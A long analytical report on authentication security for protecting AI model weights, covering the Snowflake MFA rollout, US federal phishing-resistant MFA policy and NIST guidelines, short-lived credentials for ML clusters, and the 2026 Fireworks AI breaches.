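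Critics replied that Snowflake, which holds so much sensitive data, should require MFA by default. Carelessness might explain why one customer left MFA off, but well over a hundred did, so the default setting was probably part of the cause.

Optional MFA leaves gaps even at careful companies. Suppose a customer has 200 accounts, each with a 99 per cent chance of having MFA turned on. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one account lacks MFA is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A thief needs only one account that lacks MFA and has access to the data.

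Snowflake could have required MFA for people in new accounts well before October 2024, when it began to do so. It had a reasonable argument for not changing existing accounts overnight, since customers' programs also logged in with passwords and a sudden ban on passwords would have broken those programs. That argument doesn't apply to new accounts.

Snowflake declined to tell Cybersecurity Dive how many customers used MFA or how many still logged in with only a password. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the victims were unusually careless or typical but unlucky. *The New Strong Authentication Hub* now describes Snowflake's approach to security as a "shared destiny model" with customers.

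### The end of password-only logins

Snowflake originally said it would block password-only logins by November 2025. It moved the final deadline to August 2026 and then to October 2026, about two and a half years after the thefts began. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* attributes the last extension to customers' complaints that the earlier timetable was too complex.

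| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | MFA became the default for people in new customer accounts |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | Everyone using a password on Snowsight, Snowflake's web interface, needed MFA |
| May to July 2026 | New users needed MFA in every tool, and customers could no longer create software accounts that used passwords |
| August to October 2026 | The same rules applied to all existing users and software accounts |

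The Snowsight requirement also started late. Snowflake planned to introduce it in May 2025 while temporarily exempting other tools, such as Microsoft's Power BI (Snowflake, 2025). The company then withdrew the change, according to *Mandatory multi-factor authentication on Snowsight login (Temporarily disabled)*, and replaced it with a later one. Until the final phase, a thief with an existing user's password could therefore log in through a tool other than Snowsight.

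In the final phase, Snowflake gave each customer its own enforcement date, the last of them in October 2026. People can still sign in with only a password to trial accounts and to reader accounts, which customers use to share data with outsiders, although Krebs wrote in September that Snowflake had made MFA mandatory on all accounts. A Chinese edition of Snowflake's timetable also lists Snowflake Postgres, a database product, as an exception.

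The new rules still allow logins that are not phishing-resistant. Snowflake accepts passkeys, but it also accepts authentication apps, whose codes an attacker can capture with a relay. The rules don't apply to people who use single sign-on, so those users' protection depends on their identity provider.

Forgotten accounts are a particular problem because Snowflake asks users who have no second factor to set one up when they next log in. A thief with an old password might be able to log in to an abandoned account and register their own phone. Administrators should therefore disable inactive accounts before MFA becomes mandatory. *Strong Authentication Hub (Preview)* (2026) describes a tool Snowflake released in February 2026 that helps find these accounts and also lists users who have logged in with only a password.

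### Accounts used by software

Snowflake labels accounts as belonging to a person or a service, and treats unlabelled accounts as belonging to people. A program using an unlabelled account may therefore get an MFA prompt that it cannot answer.

During the transition, programs could keep using passwords through accounts labeled LEGACY_SERVICE. The final phase converts those accounts to ordinary service accounts, which can't use passwords. Keboola, a data company whose customers use Snowflake, warned them in *Action Required* that its rollout would start on 7 September 2026 and that they could not request an exception. Any program that still relied on a password would stop working.

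Customers can give a program an access token instead of a password, but thieves can steal tokens too, so each one needs an expiry date and a narrow allow-list. Snowflake also offers workload identity federation, which lets a program prove its identity through the cloud platform it runs on without storing a permanent secret.

### The same mistakes with model weights

Similar gaps are common in other cloud systems. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* found weak or missing credentials in 47.1 per cent of incidents in the first half of 2025, and misconfiguration in 29.4 per cent. For the second half of the year, the *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* links 83 per cent of compromises to identity issues. That category may well be broader than weak or missing credentials, so the figures do not necessarily show an increase.

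An AI developer could make any of the following mistakes. For each, one control would stop the theft.

| Mistake | How a thief could reach the weights | Control that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A storage bucket is reachable from the internet | Use a stolen key from anywhere, or no key if the bucket is public | A network allow-list containing only the training cluster and inference servers |
| Staff forget a test account | Log in with a password from an old leak | Automatic disabling after 30 days without use |
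| A vendor's laptop has an infostealer | Copy a password or live session | Access only from computers the developer manages |
| A program's key never expires | Find the key in an old script or backup | Automatic expiry within hours |

A bucket is a container for files in cloud storage. MFA would not protect a bucket that somebody had accidentally made public, because anyone could read it without logging in. The developer should apply the allow-list to the entire cloud account, so that a researcher who changes one bucket's settings can't remove the protection.

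A test account is dangerous if somebody once gave it permission to read a real checkpoint. Requiring MFA may not protect the account, because a thief might be able to register the second factor, as with an abandoned Snowflake account. Automatically disabling unused accounts avoids this, even if everyone has forgotten that they exist.

The developer could lend the vendor a managed laptop and have the storage gateway check for that laptop at every request, not only at login. Malware on the vendor's own computer could not then steal a login that works elsewhere. The developer would still have to keep malware off the managed laptop.

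Expiry would make a program's old keys useless to a group like UNC5537, which bought logins that other criminals had collected over several years. It would not stop a thief who used a key within minutes of stealing it.

The developer should test these controls with a dummy weights file. To test the allow-list, a member of the security team could try to access the file from a home connection with the VPN off, using a managed laptop and a valid test credential. To test the device check, they could try from an unmanaged laptop on an allowed network. They should test each control separately, because an attempt blocked by the allow-list would not show whether the device check also worked.

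## The United States federal mandate and what reaches AI developers

Snowflake took more than two years after the thefts to require its existing customers to use MFA. By then the US government had ordered its own agencies to go further and stop using login methods that a fake site can relay. That order does not apply to private AI developers, but contracts, state laws and European rules impose some weaker duties on them.

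### What agencies have to do

*Executive Order 14028* (Biden, 2021) required civilian agencies to adopt MFA within 180 days, by 8 November 2021. Agencies had to report their progress every 60 days, and any that missed the deadline had to explain why in writing. The order did not specify a kind of MFA, so an agency could have complied by using text-message codes.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, closed that gap in January 2022 with memorandum M-22-09, *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022). The memorandum required phishing-resistant MFA for agencies' staff, contractors and partners. Partners are outside users who need a strong login, such as companies that submit financial information. "Zero trust" means that a system checks each user and device instead of trusting a request because of where it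 comes from.

Agencies had to stop supporting text messages, voice calls, one-time codes and push notifications for these users' routine logins. The government's PIV smart cards were the main replacement, and agencies could use FIDO2 where the cards were impractical. The deadline was 30 September 2024, the end of the fiscal year.

The rule for the public is less strict. Government websites that support MFA had one year to offer a phishing-resistant option, but people can still choose a weaker method because some lack suitable devices.

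M-22-09 also addresses several weaknesses that attackers have used elsewhere. Account recovery must be rare and difficult, for example by requiring an identity check in person or on live video. Agencies must enforce MFA at the application, usually through single sign-on, and not only at the VPN. When authorizing access, they must consider at least one fact about the user's device, such as whether its software is up to date.

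Young told agencies to treat a connection from the internal network as no safer than one from the public internet, and eventually to stop asking users to log in to networks. RAND's SL2, by contrast, allows access to weights only from the internal network or through a VPN. An AI developer can reasonably follow both, as long as the network restriction does not replace a full login at the application.

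### How NIST defines phishing resistance

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) define a login protocol as phishing-resistant if it keeps the user's secrets and valid login responses from an impostor site "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person logging in). Any code the user types by hand fails this test.

NIST accepts two designs for phishing-resistant authentication. FIDO2 uses verifier name binding, which ties the login to the site's domain name, and smart cards use channel binding, which ties the login to one encrypted connection.

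Channel binding is the stronger of the two. If an attacker obtained a fraudulent certificate for the real site's name and diverted the victim's traffic, the name would pass the browser's check, so a FIDO2 login could succeed through the attacker's server. A smart card's signature would still fail because it depends on the connection, not the name. This attack takes far more skill than renting a phishing kit, so the difference matters mainly to developers that expect state-backed attackers.

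NIST also sorts logins into three authentication assurance levels, AAL1 to AAL3:

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | One | Two | Two, including a private key that cannot leave its hardware |
| Phishing resistance | Not required | The site must offer it, and agencies must require it of staff, contractors and partners | Required |
| Synced passkeys | Allowed | Allowed on conditions | Not allowed |
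| Longest time before a new login | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (required) |
| Longest idle time | No limit required | 1 hour (recommended) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

A synced passkey qualifies at AAL2 only if the service that copies it between devices stores it encrypted and protects access to it with MFA. For federal staff, the agency must also control the account that syncs the passkey, so an employee's personal Apple or Google account would not qualify. The agency must also manage the devices so that nobody can copy the passkey to an unapproved one.

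NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* also points out that no FIDO2 credential can be canceled centrally. An agency can cancel a smart card by adding its certificate to a list that other systems check. FIDO2 has no such list, so someone has to remove the public key from each site that holds it. NIST's remedy is single sign-on, which leaves fewer sites holding a key.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind FIDO2, objected to an earlier edition of NIST's digital identity guidelines because it put phishable and phishing-resistant methods at the same level, which could lead buyers to treat them as equal. The 2025 edition still allows both at AAL2. A supplier that advertises "AAL2" may be selling one-time app codes, which can be phished, so a buyer should ask whether the product resists phishing.

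Critics also say the rules for adding login methods let a user who has logged in at a lower level register an authenticator that counts at a higher one. An attacker with a stolen password might then be able to add their own security key.

AAL3 is a good minimum for people who can open an AI developer's weights, because it rules out synced passkeys and codes. However, its 12-hour session limit is far too long. RAND's SL2 suggests a fresh login after about 60 seconds.

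### How far agencies got

Shortly before the September 2024 deadline, the federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana, said that agencies had completed an average of 87 per cent of their zero trust work. The largest agencies were all in the high 90s, according to SC Media's *zero trust adoption almost completed by most federal agencies*. But three months later, OMB's *2024 Impact Report* (2024) stated that only 52 per cent of the largest agencies had achieved more than 90 per cent of the milestones in Executive Order 14028.

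Both figures cover more than phishing-resistant login. In OMB's scoring system, protective measures account for 40 of 100 points, shared among MFA, encryption, software updates and other controls. An agency could therefore score above 90 while some of its staff still logged in by typing codes.

Officials have described progress on MFA only in general terms. The White House's cyber office reported in May 2024 that the "vast majority" of agencies had made progress on phishing-resistant MFA, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies prep for next phase of ‘zero trust’ cyber upgrades*. Federal News Network also reported that Chris DeRusha, then the federal chief information security officer, had earlier said that most agencies had MFA at the network layer and were moving towards phishing-resistant methods. M-22-09 told agencies not to rely on MFA at the network layer.

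Auditors have been harsher. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 18 of 23 major agencies with ineffective security programmes in 2021 and 15 in 2022, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*. These ratings cover whole programmes. Agencies and inspectors told GAO that the underlying measures should better account for risk and agency size.

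At the Department of the Interior, practice was far behind orders. In August 2022, the department's acting chief information officer told every bureau to finish moving to phishing-resistant credentials by the end of the 2024 fiscal year (Hartley, 2022, *Implementation of Multi-Factor Authentication using Phishing-Resistant Credentials Directive*). Five months later, the department's inspector general reported that 25 of its 28 most important systems did not consistently use multi-factor authentication of any kind. The inspectors had also cracked 21 per cent of active users' passwords.

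Some agencies were still struggling after the deadline. FedScoop reported that an audit for the 2025 fiscal year found identity management and access controls deficient at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which disputes the review. It also reported that the Small Business Administration fell below the federal baseline that year in nine of ten areas, all except incident response.

Most federal employees probably now use a phishing-resistant method for their main login, since agencies already issued smart cards. The remaining gaps are likely in older applications and among people without cards. None of these figures measures how large the gaps are.

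### Staff without smart cards, old systems and cost

The Department of Agriculture had thousands of workers who could not use PIV cards. Seasonal workers did not qualify for one, and some laboratory staff could not carry one because decontamination would damage it. Many of these workers had been logging in with passwords. According to a CISA case study from November 2024, the department extended FIDO login to about 40,000 users, mostly through Windows Hello for Business, which keeps the private key in the computer's security chip. The department already had a central login service, so it could add FIDO there instead of changing every application.

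A key stored on one computer suits people who have their own laptops. On shared workstations, each user would have to register separately on every machine they used. A portable security key avoids this. AI developers may have the same problem in data centres, where several technicians use one terminal.

Old systems are harder to fix because many cannot accept modern logins. According to FedScoop, Martorana said that one agency faced an "extraordinary burden" of old technology. For systems that agencies cannot soon modernise, M-22-09 allows a partial solution in which a separate gateway issues the user a temporary credential for the old system. The memorandum warns agencies not to use these gateways as a general substitute for MFA.

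In May 2024, an OMB official said the office was also still exploring how to cover industrial equipment and connected devices. But the official defended the policy, saying that traditional MFA "is not really a defensible architecture", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *OMB explores addressing MFA needs for applications, operational technology in federal agencies* (2024).

M-22-09 came with little new money. It told agencies to pay for the first two years from their existing budgets or to apply to sources such as the Technology Modernization Fund. OMB lists 59 investments from that fund between 2021 and 2024, worth about $1 billion, but they ranged from cybersecurity to public websites.

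Adopting phishing-resistant authentication is easier for a young AI company in nearly every respect. It has few old systems, and its staff mostly have their own laptops. If a security key costs $50, two keys each for 2,000 employees would cost $200,000, about 0.3% of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The policy continued after the deadline. *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (Young, 2025), issued in January 2025, told agencies to keep improving their zero trust defences. A day later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14144, which told agencies to begin using commercial phishing-resistant standards such as WebAuthn more widely.

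President Trump's Executive Order 14306, signed in June 2025, removed large parts of Biden's January order, including a section on digital identity documents and a plan to put stricter security attestations into software suppliers' contracts. Neither order revoked M-22-09, so agencies still had to use phishing-resistant login. NIST's new guidelines, published in July 2025, restate that duty.

In January 2026, OMB made its standard security form for software suppliers voluntary, the change with the most effect on private companies. A critic told CyberScoop that the move was the "first major policy step back" on cybersecurity under Trump.

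### What binds a private developer

M-22-09 covers a private company's employees only when they log in to an agency's systems. An engineer at an AI company who helps an agency install a model must use a phishing-resistant method for the agency's account, but can still use text-message codes to log in to the company's own training cluster.

Other rules and guidance concern the developer's own systems, though few of them are specific about logins:

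| Text | Who has to follow it | What it says about logins |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's software supplier form | Suppliers, if an agency chooses to require it | MFA |
| NIST SP 800-171 | Defence contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information | MFA |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) | Nobody; it is advice | "phishing-resistant multifactor authentication" |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, security chapter (2025) | Developers that sign it | "multi-factor authentication" |
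| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from 1 January 2027 | Nothing |

President Biden ordered guidance for the government's software suppliers that would include "multi-factor, risk-based authentication and conditional access across the enterprise". Agencies then collected signed statements in which suppliers said they followed such practices. The wording never required phishing resistance, and an agency can now choose not to ask for these statements.

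Defence contracts are stricter about who must comply, but they do not require phishing-resistant authentication. SP 800-171, the standard they apply, requires MFA for administrators and for anyone who logs in over a network, and one-time codes from an app can meet this requirement. The standard covers only systems that hold the government's information, so a developer could keep a military customer's documents on a compliant network and its own model weights on another network that the standard does not cover.

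FedRAMP, the federal programme for assessing cloud services, has a similar limit. It examines the service an agency buys. If a developer runs a model on a separate government service, the assessment would probably cover the copy of the weights there, but not the original checkpoint in the research environment.

The US National Security Agency published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is the only text in the table that explicitly recommends phishing resistance. It also recommends MFA and dedicated computers for administrators, and isolated storage for weights. But the guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that run AI systems made by others. After a theft, a customer or a court might still use it to judge whether the developer had been careless.

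The EU's AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having systemic risk. The code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Its signatories commit to limiting access to unreleased weights to the people and software that need it, enforcing that limit with MFA, and reviewing that access at least every six months. They may instead use other measures that achieve the same aims.

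The code does not define MFA, so a passcode from an authenticator app would appear to satisfy its wording. However, signatories must also set a security goal that covers outside criminals and insiders. Criminals can rent relays that capture these passcodes, so a developer that used passcodes to protect its weights would struggle to argue that it had met that goal.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The law leaves the choice of practices to the developer and does not mention logins. New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework that covers cybersecurity, but does not mention logins either.

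These laws could still make a login method binding. If a developer's framework states that everyone who can open the weights uses a hardware key, California can fine the company up to $1 million for breaking that commitment. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise only "industry-standard access controls". Customers and regulators should look for specific commitments and ask questions about vague ones.

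SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, so California's attorney general could ask them about NIST's guidelines. Its incident-reporting rules are weaker, because a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer might therefore not have to report that someone had used a stolen password to copy a model.

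### Whether a law should name the login method

The best argument for a legal requirement is that companies have been slow to adopt stronger login methods voluntarily, even where the risk was obvious. Well over a hundred Snowflake customers left MFA off, and the companies Okta studied mostly waited for a warning before widely adopting phishing-resistant login. A developer also bears only part of the harm from a theft, because a stolen model may hurt people who are neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders. A rule about login methods is also easy to audit, because an inspector can export the list of accounts and see which ones still accept a login code.

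However, login rules can become outdated. For years, many organisations made staff change their passwords regularly and include special characters. M-22-09 ordered agencies to drop both rules within a year because they led people to choose weaker passwords. If Congress had written those rules into a statute, removing them would have required another act. A law passed in 2015 might well have required text-message codes, which can be phished.

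A narrow rule could also draw money away from defenses against whatever attackers try next. A developer could give every employee a security key, pass inspection, and still lose its weights through a careless help desk or a stolen session. A rule written for human users would have to exempt training jobs and other programs, or it would stop them from working.

These objections apply mainly to laws that name a product or a technique. NIST's definition describes a property, and both smart cards and FIDO2 meet it although they work differently. A law could require phishing-resistant login for everyone who can open the weights or administer the identity provider, and leave the definition to guidelines that NIST can revise. The law should apply the same standard to adding and replacing login methods.

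That would be a modest demand on leading developers, who can afford the keys and already have good reason to use them. Requiring it of every company that trains a model would be harder to justify, so SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million a year is a sensible place to start. The threshold's main weakness is that it could miss a small company that holds a copy of a large developer's weights, for example to run the model for customers. The large developer should have to impose the same login rule on that company by contract.

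## Short-lived credentials for machine learning clusters

Even if every employee logged in with a security key, most access to model weights would not involve one, because programs do most of the reading and writing. Training jobs save checkpoints through the night, and data loaders constantly open files to feed training examples to the processors. Build systems rebuild software whenever somebody changes the code, and AI agents may keep working for hours after a researcher has gone home. If a run saves a checkpoint every hour for 30 days, and 500 machines each write part of it, the storage system receives 360,000 write requests, far too many for people to approve each one by touching a key.

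These programs need their own credentials. Traditionally, someone creates a secret once, saves it where the program can find it, and leaves it there for years.

### Permanent secrets and how they leak

| Secret | What it opens | Common ways it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| SSH private key | The command line of any server that lists the matching public key | Copies on old laptops, shared disks and backups |
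| Cloud access key | Storage and other cloud services | Code, notebooks and configuration files |
| Repository token | Source code, and sometimes model files | Build logs, scripts and chat messages |

SSH is the standard way to open a command line on a remote computer. Each server keeps a list of public keys it accepts, and these lists grow as people and projects come and go. In slides about the software company Intercom's systems, Sheridan (2017) quotes NIST's warning that many organisations don't know how many SSH keys they have configured or who holds copies.

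Leaked secrets often keep working for years. For *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), Truffle Security searched a copy of 224 million public code repositories assembled to train AI models. In July 2026 it tried each credential it found on the service that had issued it, and 543,699 still worked. Half of these had been public for more than 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009. The largest group, 69,041, belonged to Google Cloud service accounts, the kind a training job might use.

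GitHub, which hosts the repositories, now blocks uploads that contain a secret it recognises, unless the developer overrides the block. Truffle Security found that this roughly halved the leak rate for those types, but 51.8 per cent of the working credentials were of types that GitHub does not block by default. Truffle Security sells a tool for finding secrets, and many of the leaked secrets may not give access to anything valuable. However, the count leaves out older versions of the code, where secrets often remain after developers delete them from the current version.

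Secrets are probably more common in private code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, though GitGuardian also sells secret-scanning software. About 28 per cent of the incidents it studied began outside repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira. GitGuardian also retested credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64 per cent still worked in January 2026.

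Build systems are valuable targets because they hold credentials for many projects. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through shared software packages, and found 33,185 different secrets. Build machines made up 59 per cent of those infected. Nobody logs in to most build machines, so giving staff security keys would have done little to protect the secrets stored there.

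### SSH certificates for people

An SSH certificate replaces the list of keys on each server with a signed statement that expires. Administrators first create a certificate authority, a service with its own signing key, and copy its public key to every server. After that, a researcher's day might begin like this:

1. The researcher logs in to the identity provider with a security key.
2. The researcher's laptop creates a new SSH key pair and sends the public key to the authority.
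3. The authority checks the login and looks up the researcher's roles. It then signs a certificate that is valid for, say, eight hours.
4. The researcher connects to a server. The laptop presents the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
5. The server checks the authority's signature, the dates and the roles. If they are in order, it opens the session and records who connected.

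An SSH certificate's fields include the public key, a serial number, an identifier, the start and end times, and "principals", which are names the server compares with its own rules (Miller, 2026, *SSH Certificate Format*). Keybase's *SSH Certificate Authorities (CAs)* explains that companies often use principals for roles or groups. For example, a certificate might carry the identifier "a.researcher" and the principal "evaluation-read", and a server that holds unreleased weights could refuse anyone whose certificate lacks that principal.

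The identifier in each certificate also helps with shared accounts. Research teams often log in to a cluster under one account, such as "research", so that everyone can use the same files. If they share a key, the log shows only that somebody used "research", but if each person logs in to that account with their own certificate, the log also contains that person's identifier.

This system works for large companies. Facebook's *Scalable and secure access with SSH* describes using certificates to give thousands of engineers access to thousands of servers. According to Teleport, which sells access software, Facebook also collects logs of certificate use in real time.

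Expiry prevents new connections but doesn't close existing ones. A researcher who connects at 9 a.m. and leaves the window open could still be connected the following week, and so could an intruder, so the server needs a separate limit on session length. If the company has to cancel a certificate early, it must send the serial number to every server, which is another reason to keep lifetimes short.

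### Identities for jobs

A training job can't log in with a security key to get a certificate, so something else has to confirm its identity. This is usually the system that started the job, because it already has a record of what it started and for whom.

In the simplest arrangement, the job exchanges a signed identity for a cloud token:

1. The build system or scheduler gives the job a signed statement. It names the project, the job and the service that should accept the statement, and expires within minutes.
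2. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider's token service.
3. The token service checks the signature with the issuer's public key, then compares the details with a rule that an administrator wrote beforehand, such as "evaluation jobs from this project may read this folder".
4. If the details match, the service returns a token that typically lasts an hour.
5. The job uses the token to open the files.

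This works much like an OpenID Connect login, with a job in place of the user. Developers don't have to store a cloud key in the code, where it could leak. The weak point is the administrator's rule for which jobs to accept. Public build services sign statements for all their customers, so a rule that checks only the signature would also accept a job from another customer's project. The rule must name the exact project and, for anything near the weights, the approved version of the code.

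Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, issues its own identity tokens. Its older service-account tokens never expired. Its newer "bound" tokens expire, name the service they are for, and belong to one pod (a running copy of a program). Kubernetes writes the token to a file inside the pod and replaces it before it expires. When the pod ends, Kubernetes stops accepting the token, but an outside service that checks only the signature will accept it until it expires. Administrators should look for old permanent tokens and for a compatibility setting that can keep some newer ones valid for up to a year.

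SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software, can cover machines in several clouds and data centres. It matters most to a developer that trains in one place and serves customers from another. SPIRE, a free program that implements the standard, first checks the machine and then the job:

1. A small SPIRE program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is running on. It might use a document signed by the cloud provider, or a key in the machine's security chip. This step is called attestation.
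2. The server sends the program a list of the jobs that may run on that machine.
3. A job asks the local program for an identity. The program asks the operating system which process made the request, and compares the process's details with the list.
4. If they match, the job receives a certificate with a name such as spiffe://example.com/training/run-42. The default lifetime is one hour, and the local program renews the certificate automatically.

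Two jobs can then check each other's certificates when they connect. A job needs no password to get its first credential. This solves an old problem with secret stores, where a program needed one secret to fetch the others.

All these systems still depend on a few long-lived keys. An intruder who stole a certificate authority's signing key could issue valid certificates in anyone's name, much as the SolarWinds attackers forged SAML tokens. Ordinary applications can have the same weakness. A GitHub App uses a key that never expires to request tokens that last an hour, so anyone who finds the key can keep requesting tokens until somebody deletes it. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that GitGuardian found 474 such keys that still worked, some with administrator access.

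### How much an expiry time helps

If a credential lasts for a time L and a thief steals it at a random moment, the time left is equally likely to be anything between zero and L, with an average of L ÷ 2. The chance that the credential still works at a time d after the theft is 1 − d ÷ L, or zero if d is longer than L. The last column below uses the same copying speed as the earlier cookie comparison, 100 megabytes per second.

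| Credential | Average time left | Chance it works a day later | Data a thief could copy in the average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day cloud key | 45 days | 99% | 389 terabytes |
| 8-hour SSH certificate | 4 hours | 0% | 1.4 terabytes |
| 1-hour job token | 30 minutes | 0% | 180 gigabytes |

Replacing a 90-day key with an 8-hour certificate cuts the average time a stolen credential remains valid by a factor of 270. Expiry works best against old credentials, such as the passwords used in the Snowflake thefts. The newest code in Truffle Security's collection was almost a year old when the researchers tested it, so even a 90-day limit would have made all 543,699 credentials useless.

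A thief who acts immediately is harder to stop. About 65 per cent of the time, a stolen 8-hour certificate would stay valid for the 2.8 hours needed to copy a one-terabyte model. The averages also slightly understate how long a thief has when programs renew early. If a job replaces its one-hour token every 30 minutes, the current token always has between 30 and 60 minutes left, so a thief gets 45 minutes on average.

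This arithmetic does not apply to an intruder who stays on the machine. A job renews its token by requesting a new one from a local program or reading a file, and malware running as that job can do the same. Over ten days, the intruder could collect 480 genuine tokens, one every 30 minutes. Attestation does not help, because the requests come from the right machine and job.

Short lifetimes limit an intruder's access after the company finds the intruder and rebuilds the machine, because any copied tokens stop working within the hour. With permanent keys, the security team would have to identify and replace every secret the machine had held. Cloudflare missed four out of thousands when it did this after the Okta breach. Job accounts should have no permission to create keys or accounts, because an intruder could use that permission to turn a short-lived token into lasting access.

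Two other measures help while the intruder is still present. The storage system can reject a job's token if it arrives from outside the cluster, which forces the intruder to copy the weights through the company's own network. It can also limit how much data each job reads, so that an evaluation job that needs to load a one-terabyte model once cannot read it five times.

### Long runs, large clusters and trusted networks

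Short-lived credentials are harder to use for machine learning than for ordinary business software because a training run can last for weeks, and its credentials will expire many times before it finishes. Some programs read a credential only at startup, so they would fail when it expires after an hour. A team may then ask for a 60-day token, which brings back the risk of long-lived credentials. It is better to fix the program so that it reads the current token each time it opens a file.

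Machines in a large training run renew their tokens so often that even rare failures can interrupt the run. If 4,000 machines each renew a token every 30 minutes for 30 days, they make 5.76 million renewals. If one in a million failed permanently, there would be about six failures, and in many training set-ups one missing machine halts all the others. Renewing a one-hour token at the halfway point leaves 30 minutes to retry. The machines should also stagger their renewals, because 4,000 simultaneous requests could overload the authority that issues the tokens, while the same requests spread over 30 minutes average about two per second.

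Each machine and job should have its own identity. If all 4,000 machines in a cluster share one credential, an intruder on any of them can act as the whole cluster, and operators can't tell from the log which machine to rebuild.

Older research tools make short-lived credentials difficult to adopt because their designers assumed that everyone on the network could be trusted. Slurm, a scheduler common in research computing, traditionally uses the same secret key on every machine to confirm which user sent a request. An intruder with full control of one machine could read that key and submit jobs as another user. Shared file systems often accept whatever user number a machine reports. Researchers also write and run code in web pages called notebooks, and anyone who can open a notebook can usually run commands with its owner's permissions.

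Replacing all these tools at once would be expensive and could disrupt research for months. A developer can start by putting notebooks behind a gateway that requires single sign-on and keeping finished weights off the shared file system. Jobs would then have to fetch those weights from a separate storage service that checks each job's identity. Someone who broke into the scheduler could still impersonate a job, but would have only that job's permissions.

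The authority can also fail. Misframe's *Signed SSH Certificates* (2017) describes a company that checked every SSH login against a central directory. The directory went down several times, and each time nobody could log in to any system. The company switched to certificates because each server can check them on its own.

Certificates reduce the danger from an outage but don't remove it, because the issuing service still has to supply new ones. If staff renew 8-hour certificates at evenly spread times, about a quarter of staff would be unable to open new connections by the end of a two-hour outage. Jobs that renew one-hour tokens every 30 minutes would all survive a 30-minute outage, but after an hour none could reach storage. A training run might keep computing until it next tried to save a checkpoint, then stop or lose work.

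A developer should run several copies of the authority that issues credentials, and none of them should depend on the cluster it serves. Otherwise, after a power cut, neither could start until the other was running. Tokens that only write logs could reasonably last a day, so that fewer things break at once if the authority fails. Tokens that read finished weights should stay short-lived, even if this occasionally delays an experiment.

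### The Fireworks AI breaches

Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. On 6 October it found that someone had used its internal credentials without permission. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's notice, the intruder reached secrets that a small number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs.

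The other breach began on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the intruder used the provider the next day to reach development machines and run a program on them. Fireworks detected this the same day.

The intruders took billing records, secrets and datasets. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that in the first breach they also reached "incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. 杨 describes these as unfinished model weights but does not say which breach exposed them. Fireworks linked the first breach to a financially motivated criminal group but did not say who was behind the second.

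Fireworks connected the breaches to "LLMjacking", in which thieves steal access to AI models and resell it while the victim pays the bill. Greig reports that Google's investigators have seen such charges exceed $100,000 in a day. The criminals behind the breaches were probably not looking for weights, but ordinary thieves looking for tokens may come across them, so a developer can't assume that only a rival or a foreign government would reach its weights.

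Several customers traced losses to Fireworks. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, published the clearest account, *An update on our recent security incident*. It had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket containing records of coding agents' work, mostly from 2025. An attacker obtained the key and copied the records. A few contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, and the attacker used these to enter other services Cursor relied on.

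The storage key could only read files, but the attacker found credentials in those files that allowed more than reading. On 29 October the attacker used one to place malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace, where up to 5,000 users may have downloaded them over about 11 hours.

Expiry might have broken this chain. A 90-day credential created in 2025 would have stopped working by the end of March 2026, about seven months before the attack. Cursor has since replaced all credentials used on its internal systems and tried to restrict each supplier's credentials to their intended locations.

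An attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a separate cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, and Uber's alerts never went off, according to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*. The breach affected more than 149,000 Uber users, as Lilly (2026) reports in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*. A login with a supplier's real credential looks normal unless the alert also checks where the login came from and how much data was read.

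Customers also learned the details slowly. Notion, a workspace-software company, says in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that Fireworks told it on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data. Notion investigated and found synthetic test data but no customer data. As a precaution, it disconnected from Fireworks by the morning of 3 November and deleted its data there on 4 November. Two days later, Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and the data turned out to include transcripts of AI chats. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into those chats.

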